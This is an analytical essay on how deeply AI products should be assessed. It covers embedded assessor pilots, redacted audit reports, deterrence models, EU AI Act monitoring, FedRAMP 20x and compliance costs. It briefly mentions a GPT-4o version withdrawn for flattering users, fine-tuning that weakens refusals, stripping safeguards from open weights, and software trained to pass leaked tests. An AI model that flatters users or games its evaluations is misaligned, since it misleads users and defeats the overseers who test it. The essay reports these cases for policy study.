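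Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to grant and approves which staff take part. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the documents resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but six weeks is typical of AAL-1.

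*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes critics who said the assessors' access to OpenAI was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

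Companies do have a reason to limit auditors' access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that access to technical information, such as code and logs, allows better assurance but makes leaks more likely. They suggest giving auditors different levels of access, or having them work in an environment that data can't leave. Another option is an internal audit team that reports to the board, which lowers the security risk but raises more doubts about independence.

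### What the auditor knows and what the reader learns

An evaluator can have excellent access and still give the public little assurance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

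The chair of a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could not give the committee the redacted information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. METR may well be right, but a reader's confidence depends on METR's reputation, and a less reputable evaluator could publish the same kind of report.

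OpenAI's agreements restrict the publication of whole categories of findings. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

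These restrictions make a favourable public report less informative than the work behind it. Suppose an assessor finds 80% of serious problems, but half of those findings concern internal models and are left out of the public report. A reader of that report would miss 60% of the problems, compared with the assessor's 20%. Both Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which helps if readers treat such a notice as a warning. Readers would learn much less from a notice that appeared in every report, whether or not the assessor found anything.

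### Whether readers notice the level

A stated level is useful only if readers understand it and act on it. Accounting researchers have tested whether readers do since at least the 1980s. In *Audit Reports and the Loan Decision*, Johnson, Pany and White (1983) asked bank loan officers to consider a loan to a company, and varied how much work an outside accountant had done on its accounts. The officers had more confidence in the accounts when the accountant had done more work, but the amount of work had no significant effect on whether they would lend or what interest they would charge.

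Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, ran an experiment with 145 business students. They varied whether a company's sustainability report came with assurance, whether the assurance was reasonable or limited, and whether a large accounting firm or a specialist consultant provided it. Assurance made the information seem more reliable. The level of assurance mattered mainly in combination with the type of provider. Participants had more confidence in reasonable assurance from an accounting firm than from a consultant, but when the assurance was limited, the type of provider made no significant difference.

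Professionals may react more strongly. Rivière-Giordano, Giordano-Spring and Cho (2018) asked 108 financial analysts in France for investment recommendations on companies with different levels of assurance on their environmental disclosures. The analysts were less inclined to recommend a company with a low level of assurance than one with none. They evidently noticed the level, but their reaction was odd, since some checking should not make a disclosure less believable than no checking. Perhaps they wondered why the company had not bought a higher level of assurance.

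Readers can tell the levels apart in some conditions, but they don't reliably give each the right weight. The experiments probably overstate how often people notice the difference, because participants had a short set of papers and a reason to read them. An employer choosing CV-screening software may see only a logo on a website. None of these studies tested reports on AI, where readers also have to judge what "API access" or "gray-box access" lets an auditor find.

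### One mark for several depths

If a mark doesn't show how deep the assessment was, even a careful reader can't tell. The CE mark, for example, covers both self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. Suppose an AI audit certificate also covered two kinds of audit. Of 1,000 developers, 20% have an unsafe system. Half of the developers choose a deep audit, which misses 10% of unsafe systems, and half choose a light one, which misses 50%. Every safe system passes.

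| | Certificates | Unsafe systems with a certificate | Chance that a certified system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audit | 410 | 10 | 2.4% |
| Light audit | 450 | 50 | 11.1% |
| All certificates | 860 | 60 | 7.0% |

A customer who sees only the certificate has to assume a 7.0% risk for every product. That overstates the risk for developers that paid for the deep audit and understates it for the others. A developer can switch to the light audit, save perhaps $500,000 and look the same to customers. If all of them did so, the risk customers have to assume would rise to 11.1%. George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay a price that drives the good ones off the market.

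Printing the level on the certificate would let the more thorough developers charge for their extra assurance. But the experiment with French analysts suggests that a low level might look worse than none, in which case a developer that can't afford the deep audit may prefer no audit. A regulator can prevent that by making the lowest level compulsory, so that no competitor can look better by skipping it.

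## Checking after release instead of before

An authority can also let a product go on sale after a light check and examine it thoroughly later, or only if something goes wrong. One reason to do this is that testing before release can't fully reproduce real use or reliably find very rare failures. Once a product is on sale, customers use it in more ways than any tester could, and inspectors can ignore the many products that nobody buys.

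Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emission checks before sale because their software recognised the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and measured 5 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The road tests revealed the excess emissions, but cars with this software had been on sale since the 2009 model year.

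### When a later check is enough

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules that apply in advance with liability for harm afterwards. He argued that liability works poorly if victims are unlikely to sue or the firm can't pay for the damage. Checks after release have similar weaknesses. A light check at entry is enough only if:

- somebody can see the harm and trace it to the product;
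- the harm done before then is small;
- the firm can repair or withdraw the product everywhere;
- the authority can make the firm pay enough that breaking the rules isn't worthwhile.

CV-screening software does badly on the first condition. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and an employer may look only at the applicants the software recommends, so neither is likely to notice if the software marks down people who have taken parental leave. The software does better on the third condition if it runs on the provider's servers, because one repair reaches every employer at once, though it doesn't give earlier applicants another chance at the job.

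The speed of correction can matter more than the quality of the first check. In a hypothetical set of 100 products, 10 are unsafe, and each of those unfairly rejects 50 applicants a month until the fault is fixed. A full check catches nine of the ten and a light check catches four. The products stay on sale for two years.

| | Unsafe products on sale | Months until correction | Applicants unfairly rejected |
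|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, no monitoring | 1 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Light check, fast correction | 6 | 3 | 900 |
| Light check, nobody notices | 6 | 24 | 7,200 |
| Full check, fast correction | 1 | 3 | 150 |

Less harm results from the light check with fast correction than from the full check alone, as long as correction takes less than four months. But if both tracks have the same monitoring, six times as much harm results from the light track. Later checks can make up for a lighter check before release only if they are stricter for the firms that took the light track. The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to every provider of a high-risk system, so they aren't stricter for those firms.

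### What makes compliance worthwhile

A model that Gary Becker published in 1968 to explain crime also applies to the fourth condition. A firm that cares only about money complies if the chance of inspection *q*, multiplied by the penalty *F*, is at least what it saves by not complying, *s*:

*qF* ≥ *s*

If a firm saves €50,000 by skipping the bias test and its paperwork, and the chance of inspection is 5%, the penalty must be at least €50,000 / 0.05, or €1 million, to deter it. A firm with 40 employees may be unable to pay that. If it would go bankrupt at €300,000, a larger fine adds no deterrence, so the authority has to inspect one firm in six to make compliance worthwhile.

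This example gives the authority only one chance to inspect. If the product is on sale for five years, with a 5% chance of inspection each year, the chance of at least one inspection is 23% and a penalty of about €221,000 is enough. Inspectors also make mistakes, and if they recognise an inadequate test only half the time, the penalty has to be about €420,000.

The model describes firms that knowingly break the rules. A firm that wrongly believes its software is fair has not calculated how much it would save by breaking the law, although the prospect of a fine may give it a reason to check.

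### Lower caps on fines for smaller firms

The AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for an SME. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the 2026 amendment extended the SME rule to small mid-caps, except for practices the Act bans. The table shows how often an authority that always imposed the maximum fine would have to inspect each kind of firm to deter it from breaking the rules to save €50,000.

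| Firm | Turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of inspection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME with 40 employees | €5 million | €150,000 | 33% |
| Larger SME | €33 million | €1 million | 5% |
| Small mid-cap, before the amendment | €100 million | €15 million | 0.3% |
| Small mid-cap, after the amendment | €100 million | €3 million | 1.7% |
| Large firm | €800 million | €24 million | 0.2% |

A 5% chance of inspection therefore easily deters the large firm but not the firm with 40 employees. Fines will usually be below the maximum, because authorities must consider the gravity of the breach and other circumstances, and member states must take smaller firms' "economic viability" into account.

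The caps are reasonable because a €15 million fine would destroy most small firms, and a fine that a firm can't pay adds no deterrence. But a lighter check at entry relies more on deterrence, which the Act weakens for the same firms. The cap is even lower for incorrect or misleading answers to an authority's questions, at 1% of turnover for an SME. The firm with 40 employees would risk at most €50,000 for misleading an inspector about a breach that could cost it €150,000. The authority could punish both, but a firm that expects the lie to go undetected may take the risk.

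An order to stop selling the product can make up the difference. If the fine is €150,000 and a suspension costs the firm another €850,000, the total reaches the €1 million in the example. For a firm with a turnover of €5 million, €850,000 is about two months of sales. Authorities could also require insurance to cover damage the firm can't pay for, or inspect small firms more often.

### Whether the prospect of inspection improves work

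The best natural experiment comes from US inspections of audit firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspections also cover foreign auditors, but for years some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

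In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in this way before the inspections began, so national habits are less likely to explain the result. None of the measures directly counts the errors an auditor missed.

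China was one of the countries that kept the inspectors out. When the inspectors gained full access in 2022, they found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined at two large firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, compared with about 40% of all audits the board reviewed that year. Eight audits is a very small sample, and inspectors choose riskier audits to review, but the result fits Lamoreaux's.

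Inspection also changes who stays in the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped serving listed companies after the 2002 reforms, and that those who left had done worse work than those who stayed. Their departure raised average quality, but a regulator who offers a lighter track to keep small firms in business may not want so many to leave.

In a study published in 2007, Benjamin Olken randomly varied the chance that the Indonesian government would audit village road projects. Raising that chance from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 20%. Much of the problem remained even when an audit was certain, perhaps because officials could explain some of the missing money or expected mild punishment.

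More inspections achieve little if violations are rarely penalized. In Gujarat, the researchers who had changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid also had the government inspect a random group of factories more than twice as often. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations but did not impose costly penalties more often, and average pollution did not fall significantly. In the deterrence model, *q* had doubled, but *F* was close to zero for most factories.

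### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance after sale and throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a template due in September 2027, three months before the rules for CV screening start.

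The CV firm would depend on employers for much of this data, because it can log every score but only the employers know whom they interviewed and hired. Checking whether the software treats ethnic groups differently also requires knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's amending regulation lets employers as well as providers process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but an employer may still prefer not to ask applicants about their ethnicity.

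Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by CV software would therefore count. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and within these limits after it or the system's user becomes aware of the incident:

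| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The provider must investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

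These deadlines work well when a medical AI system misses a tumour, since a doctor will probably discover the mistake. They work less well for discrimination in hiring, which shows up in statistics rather than in any single rejection. A provider that never compares groups may be unaware of an incident for years, and during that time the deadline doesn't start. The provider would be breaching its monitoring duty, but discovering the breach requires someone to inspect its monitoring.

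### How many inspections the authorities can manage

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties for most high-risk systems. They have strong powers on paper, including full access to a provider's documentation and its training and test data, remotely if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have failed. If an authority can't get information about the general-purpose model inside a product, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

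Since the amendment, the AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It would supervise a large AI developer's recruitment assistant built on its own model, while a national authority would still supervise the 40-person firm's product, which is built on another company's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a firm to keep its data, and recover the cost of its work from a firm that has broken the rules.

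The Act also requires member states to give their authorities enough money and permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report on these resources every two years. Member states were late in setting up the national system.

If a proper inspection takes one inspector 20 working days, an inspector can do about 11 a year, and ten inspectors could cover 5% of 2,200 products. To reach the one-in-three chance of inspection that would deter the smallest firm in the table, the authority would need about 67 inspectors. It can use its inspectors better by choosing which products to inspect, for example by following up complaints or reading providers' test results first. But firms that generate no complaints then face a lower chance of inspection, and people may not complain about discrimination that is hidden from them.

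In many cases, providers need to keep automatic logs for only six months, so an inspector who arrives a year after a complaint may find the evidence gone. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A CV product that went on sale in November 2027 and hardly changes could avoid the high-risk rules altogether.

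### Hosted models and released weights

Checking after release works unusually well for AI when the provider runs the model on its own servers. The provider can record every request, search the records for misuse and change the model for all users at once. OpenAI could start withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it, while a carmaker has to wait for customers to bring their cars to a garage.

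Hosted AI can still do damage before the provider reacts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. By then a few of the attacks had succeeded, and banning an account doesn't retrieve stolen data. A biological weapon could kill many people in its first use, so correcting the problem after the first incident would be too late.

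Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses even this much control. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model without leaving a record the developer can see. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the website Hugging Face, but other people who had copies put them back online. The Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model, but in practice the order can reach only the developer and websites that host the weights.

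The European Union's amending regulation reflects this difference in its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, can give people ways to report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the corrective measures expected of the provider depend on how it released the system, including whether the system is open-source. This is fair to open-source developers, who can't repair copies they don't control, but a model with open weights therefore needs more scrutiny before release to provide the same protection.

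Updates also make old evidence less relevant. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%. Similarly, an inspector who tests hosted CV-screening software in May could be testing a different product from the one that rejected an applicant in January. Later checks therefore depend on the provider keeping old versions, or at least enough records to reconstruct what they did.

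### Evidence that software collects

Instead of waiting for an inspection, a provider can have software check its controls continuously. The firm with 40 employees could run 300 fresh pairs of CVs through its product every week. If an update made the software treat 1% of pairs differently, the next weekly run would reveal it with a probability of 95%. An annual test might not find it for months. (Continuous monitoring is also part of the deepest audits proposed for AI developers.)

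Frequent checks find only the faults that somebody wrote them to find. Pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex reveal nothing about parental leave or foreign qualifications. Suppose a service runs for three years, software can recognise 70% of its serious faults within two days, and a yearly audit finds all the faults present at the time. If faults appear at random times:

| | Average time a fault lasts |
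|---|---|
| Yearly audit only | 6 months |
| Software checks only | 5.4 months |
| Both | 1.8 months |

The software alone is barely better than the audit, because the faults it can't recognise last until the service ends, 18 months on average. Using both cuts the average time a fault lasts by more than two-thirds. If the software could recognise 90% of faults, it would bring that average down to 1.8 months by itself. Whether the software can replace an audit therefore depends on what share of the serious faults it recognises, which the firm can learn only by looking for faults in some other way.

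### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is trying this approach on a large scale in FedRAMP, its programme for checking the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. The older track relies heavily on written descriptions of security controls. A newer track, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025 and opened more widely in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) promised "clearer, more measurable, and more reusable evidence".

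Providers on the new track report on the security outcomes listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). Software can check some of these directly, such as limits on network traffic and the automatic management of passwords and keys. Others, such as the effectiveness of staff training and executives' support for security, need human judgement. During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to check the machine-readable items at least every seven days for low-risk services and every three days for moderate-risk ones. They had to check the rest every three months.

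Outside assessors examined the checking process as well as its results. They had to establish whether the automated checks worked and covered the whole service, and could not rely on screenshots to show that a control existed. Similarly, testing whether recruiters use an override button is different from reading about the button. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), call for evidence both that a measure is in place and that it works. For example, a provider might show that its firewall has a rule against certain traffic and that the firewall blocks that traffic.

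After the first pilot phase, FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded that nearly real-time evidence could replace "static yearly manual assessments" and increase confidence. But the final rules still require providers in Class C, the middle level, to have an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year, although software has changed what the assessors look at.

The entry level, Class A, is closer to a light check followed by a fuller one. A provider can qualify with an existing SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accountant describes how well the company's security controls worked over a period. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. FedRAMP (2026) says the classes let providers "scale their investment and level of assurance" as demand grows, so it doesn't present Class A as equal to the others. A government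 agency could still use a Class A service for a year or more before the provider completes the deeper assessment.

The results so far mostly concern speed and demand. The first phase attracted 26 complete submissions, ranging from excellent to "terribly confusing", and FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of them before the phase ended. FedRAMP (2026) counted 14 qualifying submissions in the second phase and reported that reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what would count as a failure. But assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly they had to test, which is a serious gap because the programme depends on them to test the automated checks.

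Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity became the first to meet the full Class C rules, in autumn 2026. Seven services had Class A certificates by early November, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. OpenAI's ChatGPT was among more than a dozen with a Class C certificate from the pilot. The public list has marked pilot certificates separately since October, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026). FedRAMP's recaps don't compare how many security faults the old and new tracks missed, so it is too early to say whether the new one gives equal assurance.

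FedRAMP has also tried a much simpler check with a real penalty. Its messages about an urgent security problem failed to reach many providers in 2025, so it began testing every quarter whether they answer its emails. In July 2026, 652 services responded and ten did not. FedRAMP (2026) named all ten in a public notice and said they would lose their certification unless they submitted a plan within two weeks to fix their failure to respond. FedRAMP learns little about a service's security from this test, but the test costs almost nothing, covers every service (*q* is 100% in the deterrence model) and penalizes failure.

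### Allegations of invented evidence

Automated evidence can also make it easier to produce convincing documentation for a control that doesn't exist. In March 2026 an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of doing this for its customers. DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company hosts public pages listing security measures that nobody put in place. The American Bazaar quotes further allegations that Delve invented records of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions for auditors who then approved them without proper checks. Delve denied the allegations and said that independent auditors issue the final reports.

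The allegations remain unproven, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face legal trouble. The documents at issue include SOC 2 reports, which can get a cloud service into FedRAMP's Class A. If such a report were false, the light check at entry would have verified nothing about the service's actual security, and the first independent review might come only when the provider moved to a higher class.

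## Keeping the full assessment and sharing its cost

An authority worried about small firms' costs can keep the full assessment and find someone else to pay part of the bill. Whether that is sensible depends on how much of a small firm's cost comes from the assessment, and on what else the money and the examiners could be used for.

### Why the same assessment weighs more on a small firm

Much of the cost has nothing to do with size. Somebody has to read the rules, write the procedures and explain the product to an examiner, whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. A simple model is

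*C* = *F* + *vR*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *R* is the firm's revenue in millions of euros (a rough stand-in for the size of its system) and *v* is the extra cost per million. If *F* is €50,000 and *v* is €1,000, a firm with €1 million in revenue pays €51,000 and one with €100 million pays €150,000. The large firm pays three times as much, but that is 0.15% of its revenue, against 5.1% for the small firm.

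In the model, if ten of these small firms and the large one shared the cost by all paying the same percentage of revenue, the rate would be 0.6%. Each small firm's bill would fall to €6,000, while the large firm's would rise to €600,000.

### What control audits cost companies of different sizes

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes the same pattern among US listed companies. It cites a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of companies' internal spending on financial controls, which excludes the auditor's fee. Companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million on average, and larger ones spent about $1.8 million. At those averages, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend at least 0.05% of it, and one with $20 billion would spend about 0.009%.

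GAO also examined 98 companies that outgrew their exemption from the auditor's attestation. In the year they lost it, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run. These figures are approximate because auditors don't bill separately for the attestation, and the sample doesn't represent all companies. A biotechnology company that still had the exemption expected its audit fees to rise much more, from $500,000 to $1 million, and expected another $400,000 in internal costs.

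Fixed costs only partly explain why small companies pay relatively more. One study that GAO reviewed found that auditors can do less testing at large companies, whose controls are more sophisticated, but may have to do more at small ones. Some of the extra money may therefore go to checks that small companies particularly need.

In 2007 the US auditors' regulator dropped procedures it considered unnecessary from its standard for control audits. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, estimated the extra fee for companies that first crossed the threshold in 2006 and 2007, and used it to predict what exempt companies would pay. Relative to assets, the cost was still significantly higher for small companies, probably because an auditor has to plan the work, learn how the company operates and write an opinion even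 when the list of procedures is short. The data can capture only the reform's earliest effects. They also note that a disproportionate cost may still be worth paying.

### What the AI Act might cost

Most of the figures in the European debate come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out in 2020. They assumed a system that costs €170,000 to develop and a firm that does none of the required work yet. They estimated the hours this work would take and priced the firm's own labour at €32 an hour.

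| What the firm pays for | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements on data, records, information, human oversight, accuracy and security | €29,277 a year |
| Writing the technical file | €4,800 |
| A notified body's review, tests and audit | €18,200 |

Experts told the researchers that €32 was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the file would cost €9,600.

A quality management system costs far more. For this estimate, the study relies mainly on one expert at Philips, who described a medical device maker with 100 employees. Such a company would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set up a system from scratch and get one product assessed, then €71,400 a year, most of it for one employee's salary. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered these the most realistic estimates. A firm that already had a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it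 and get the product assessed.

To adapt the figures to smaller firms, the researchers treated about half of the one-off costs as fixed, let the rest vary with the number of staff, and kept the yearly costs the same for every firm. For the CV-screening firm with 40 employees, their formula gives a first-year cost of €206,000 to €302,000, or 4% to 6% of a €5 million turnover. That is nearly twice as much per employee as the 100-person firm pays.

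Outside audits and reviews make up only about 27% of that sum. The final Act doesn't require them for CV screening, so the firm would pay roughly €149,000 to €219,000 with no outside check.

### Disputes over the figures

Mueller's press release from the Center for Data Innovation, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also put the cost to a typical SME with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. In response, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration. The estimate did not account for the work that firms already do, and it apparently applied the cost of full compliance to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk.

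CEPS also called the €400,000 figure too high, but that objection is weaker because its own study puts the first-year cost at €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their impact assessment because most AI companies already had such a system.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, then turned Mueller's maximum into a minimum, writing that a quality system costs "at least" €400,000 and would reduce an average SME's profits by 40%. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece, puts a 50-person firm's initial costs at €320,000 to €600,000. Its lowest figure is about the same as the study's highest for a firm of that size.

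*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission now thinks several costs in its original impact assessment could be higher than estimated. The Commission did no separate impact assessment for the 2026 amendment, so firms and legislators are still arguing over estimates made before the Act existed.

### Doing the work and proving it

A lighter assessment can save only the cost of proving that a system is safe. The three items in the table above add up to €52,277. Removing the notified body would save 35% of that, and halving the cost of the technical file would save less than 5%. The rest pays for work such as cleaning the training data and supervising the system, which the firm has to do on either track.

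Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated its proposal for the amendment would save businesses and authorities up to €429.5 million a year. Extending the SME rules to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger firms, accounted for only €2.5 million of that.

Safety work can't always be separated from the work of proving it was done. A bias test produces evidence for an inspector, but it also tells the engineers what to repair. If a lighter track lets the firm skip the test, the track reduces safety work as well as paperwork. It is also a mistake to cite the whole cost of compliance as a reason for a lighter assessment. ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology firms, objects that postponing the rules leaves in place a cost of "hundreds of thousands of euros" per product. That is a fair complaint about the requirements, but a cheaper assessment would barely reduce that cost.

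### Lower fees

The FDA charges small companies lower fees but requires the same evidence from them. In fiscal year 2025, it charged $540,783 to review an application for premarket approval, or $135,196 if the applicant qualified as a small business. Other companies and taxpayers cover the difference.

The EU AI Act's *Article 62* also requires lower conformity assessment fees for SMEs, in proportion to their size, the size of their market and other indicators. It doesn't specify who makes up the difference, and notified bodies compete for customers. Suppose a body has 20 small customers and 10 large ones, and each costs €18,200 to assess. If the small ones pay half, the large ones have to pay €36,400 each, so they can switch to a rival that has no small customers and charges €18,200. The first body will be tempted to turn small firms away or to spend less time on them, which would make their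 assessments shallower. The FDA avoids this because no company can take its device to a rival reviewer. In Europe, a public fund could pay for the discount.

There is no evidence of the discount's effect, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The discount won't help the CV firm, which has no notified body to pay. The European Parliament and Council left Article 62 unchanged in 2026, so small mid-caps get the simplified form but not the lower fees.

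### Sandboxes and public test facilities

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. Under the amended Act, each member state must have at least one for AI, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. Access is free for SMEs apart from exceptional expenses, so the public pays most of the cost. The firm receives a report that notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take into account.

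The AI Office may also set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. It would accept only systems that the AI Office supervises, which excludes the 40-person CV firm because its product runs on another company's model. Few small firms train their own general-purpose models, so this priority may not help them much.

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British financial regulator's sandbox. Investors evidently valued a firm's entry, but the study did not measure whether the firms' products became safer. Places are also scarce. Spain accepted 12 systems into its pilot sandbox for AI in 2025. If all 27 EU member states accepted 12 a year, they would cover 324 systems a year.

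ACT calls sandbox access "a promise, not yet a guarantee" because the entry requirements are not fully settled. The German AI Association (2026) wants firms that complete a sandbox to be formally presumed to comply with the Act. That would make the programme more attractive, but officials who have advised a firm for a year may find it hard to fail its product, and the presumption would leave nobody else to do so.

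The EU and its member states have also put more than €220 million into test facilities for AI in healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. These help firms that need expensive equipment, such as a model hospital ward for testing a robot. The facilities do not cover recruitment, where the expensive part is good test data.

### Shared tests

Firms with similar products can split the cost of building a test. If a set of matched CVs costs €120,000 to develop and €5,000 to run on each product, a firm would pay €125,000 alone, but 20 firms sharing the development cost would pay €11,000 each. The examiner could then use a much better test than any of the firms could afford alone. Participants in the European Commission workshop similarly suggested a platform for sharing the cost of quality management systems.

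A shared test has to stay secret, or developers will train their software to pass it. Someone therefore has to hold the CVs, run the test for every member and replace some of the material each year, and the members have to keep paying after the first version is finished. If the test leaves something out, such as career gaps, none of the 20 products will be tested on it.

Suitable test data can be hard to find. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired specialist testers with 17 organisations that used AI, and concluded that firms should not expect ready-made test data to fit their application. Screening CVs for nurses in Germany may need different test data from screening CVs for programmers in Ireland, so fewer firms could share each set.

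### Evidence from the supplier of the model

If 500 firms build products on one language model, its developer can test it once and give them all the results. The developer pays for the testing upfront and recovers the cost through its prices. The AI Act supports this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

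Results about the model itself, such as where its training data came from or whether certain attacks make it reveal private information, are the easiest to reuse. Results about its behaviour in a particular task are less reliable when reused. A model developer might find that its chatbot gives men and women almost the same advice in English. But the CV firm feeds the model German CVs, adds its own instructions and turns the answers into a ranking. A one-point difference in that ranking can decide who gets an interview, so the firm still has to run the 3,000 pairs.

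Further training can also invalidate a supplier's results. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training a chat model on harmless examples could unintentionally make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

The experts behind the 2020 cost study expected that certifying an upstream component would save little, because the firm selling the final product would probably adapt the component with its own data. That may now be too pessimistic, since suppliers of general-purpose models do far more of the development than suppliers did then. Evidence can also be hard to get. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief from October 2025, reports difficulties in obtaining compliance information for high-risk systems, particularly from open-source models. Someone who downloads a model from a website may have no contract with its developer and no one to ask for this information.

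Responsibility can also end up with the wrong firm. The German AI Association warns that large customers use contracts to pass compliance duties to small suppliers that don't control how the system is used. US cloud security programmes reduce confusion over who is responsible by having the supplier list which controls it operates and which it leaves to the customer. A similar list for AI models would show the CV firm which tests it still has to do.

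### Direct subsidy and the case against it

A government can also pay for the assessment. Singapore subsidises testing for SMEs, according to participants in the 2020 workshop, although the study gives no figures on the results. A subsidy could also improve the assessment if the authority chooses the examiner and pays directly, because the firm then can't shop around for a lenient one, as it could if it received a grant and hired the examiner itself. Taking that choice away from firms was one of the changes that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

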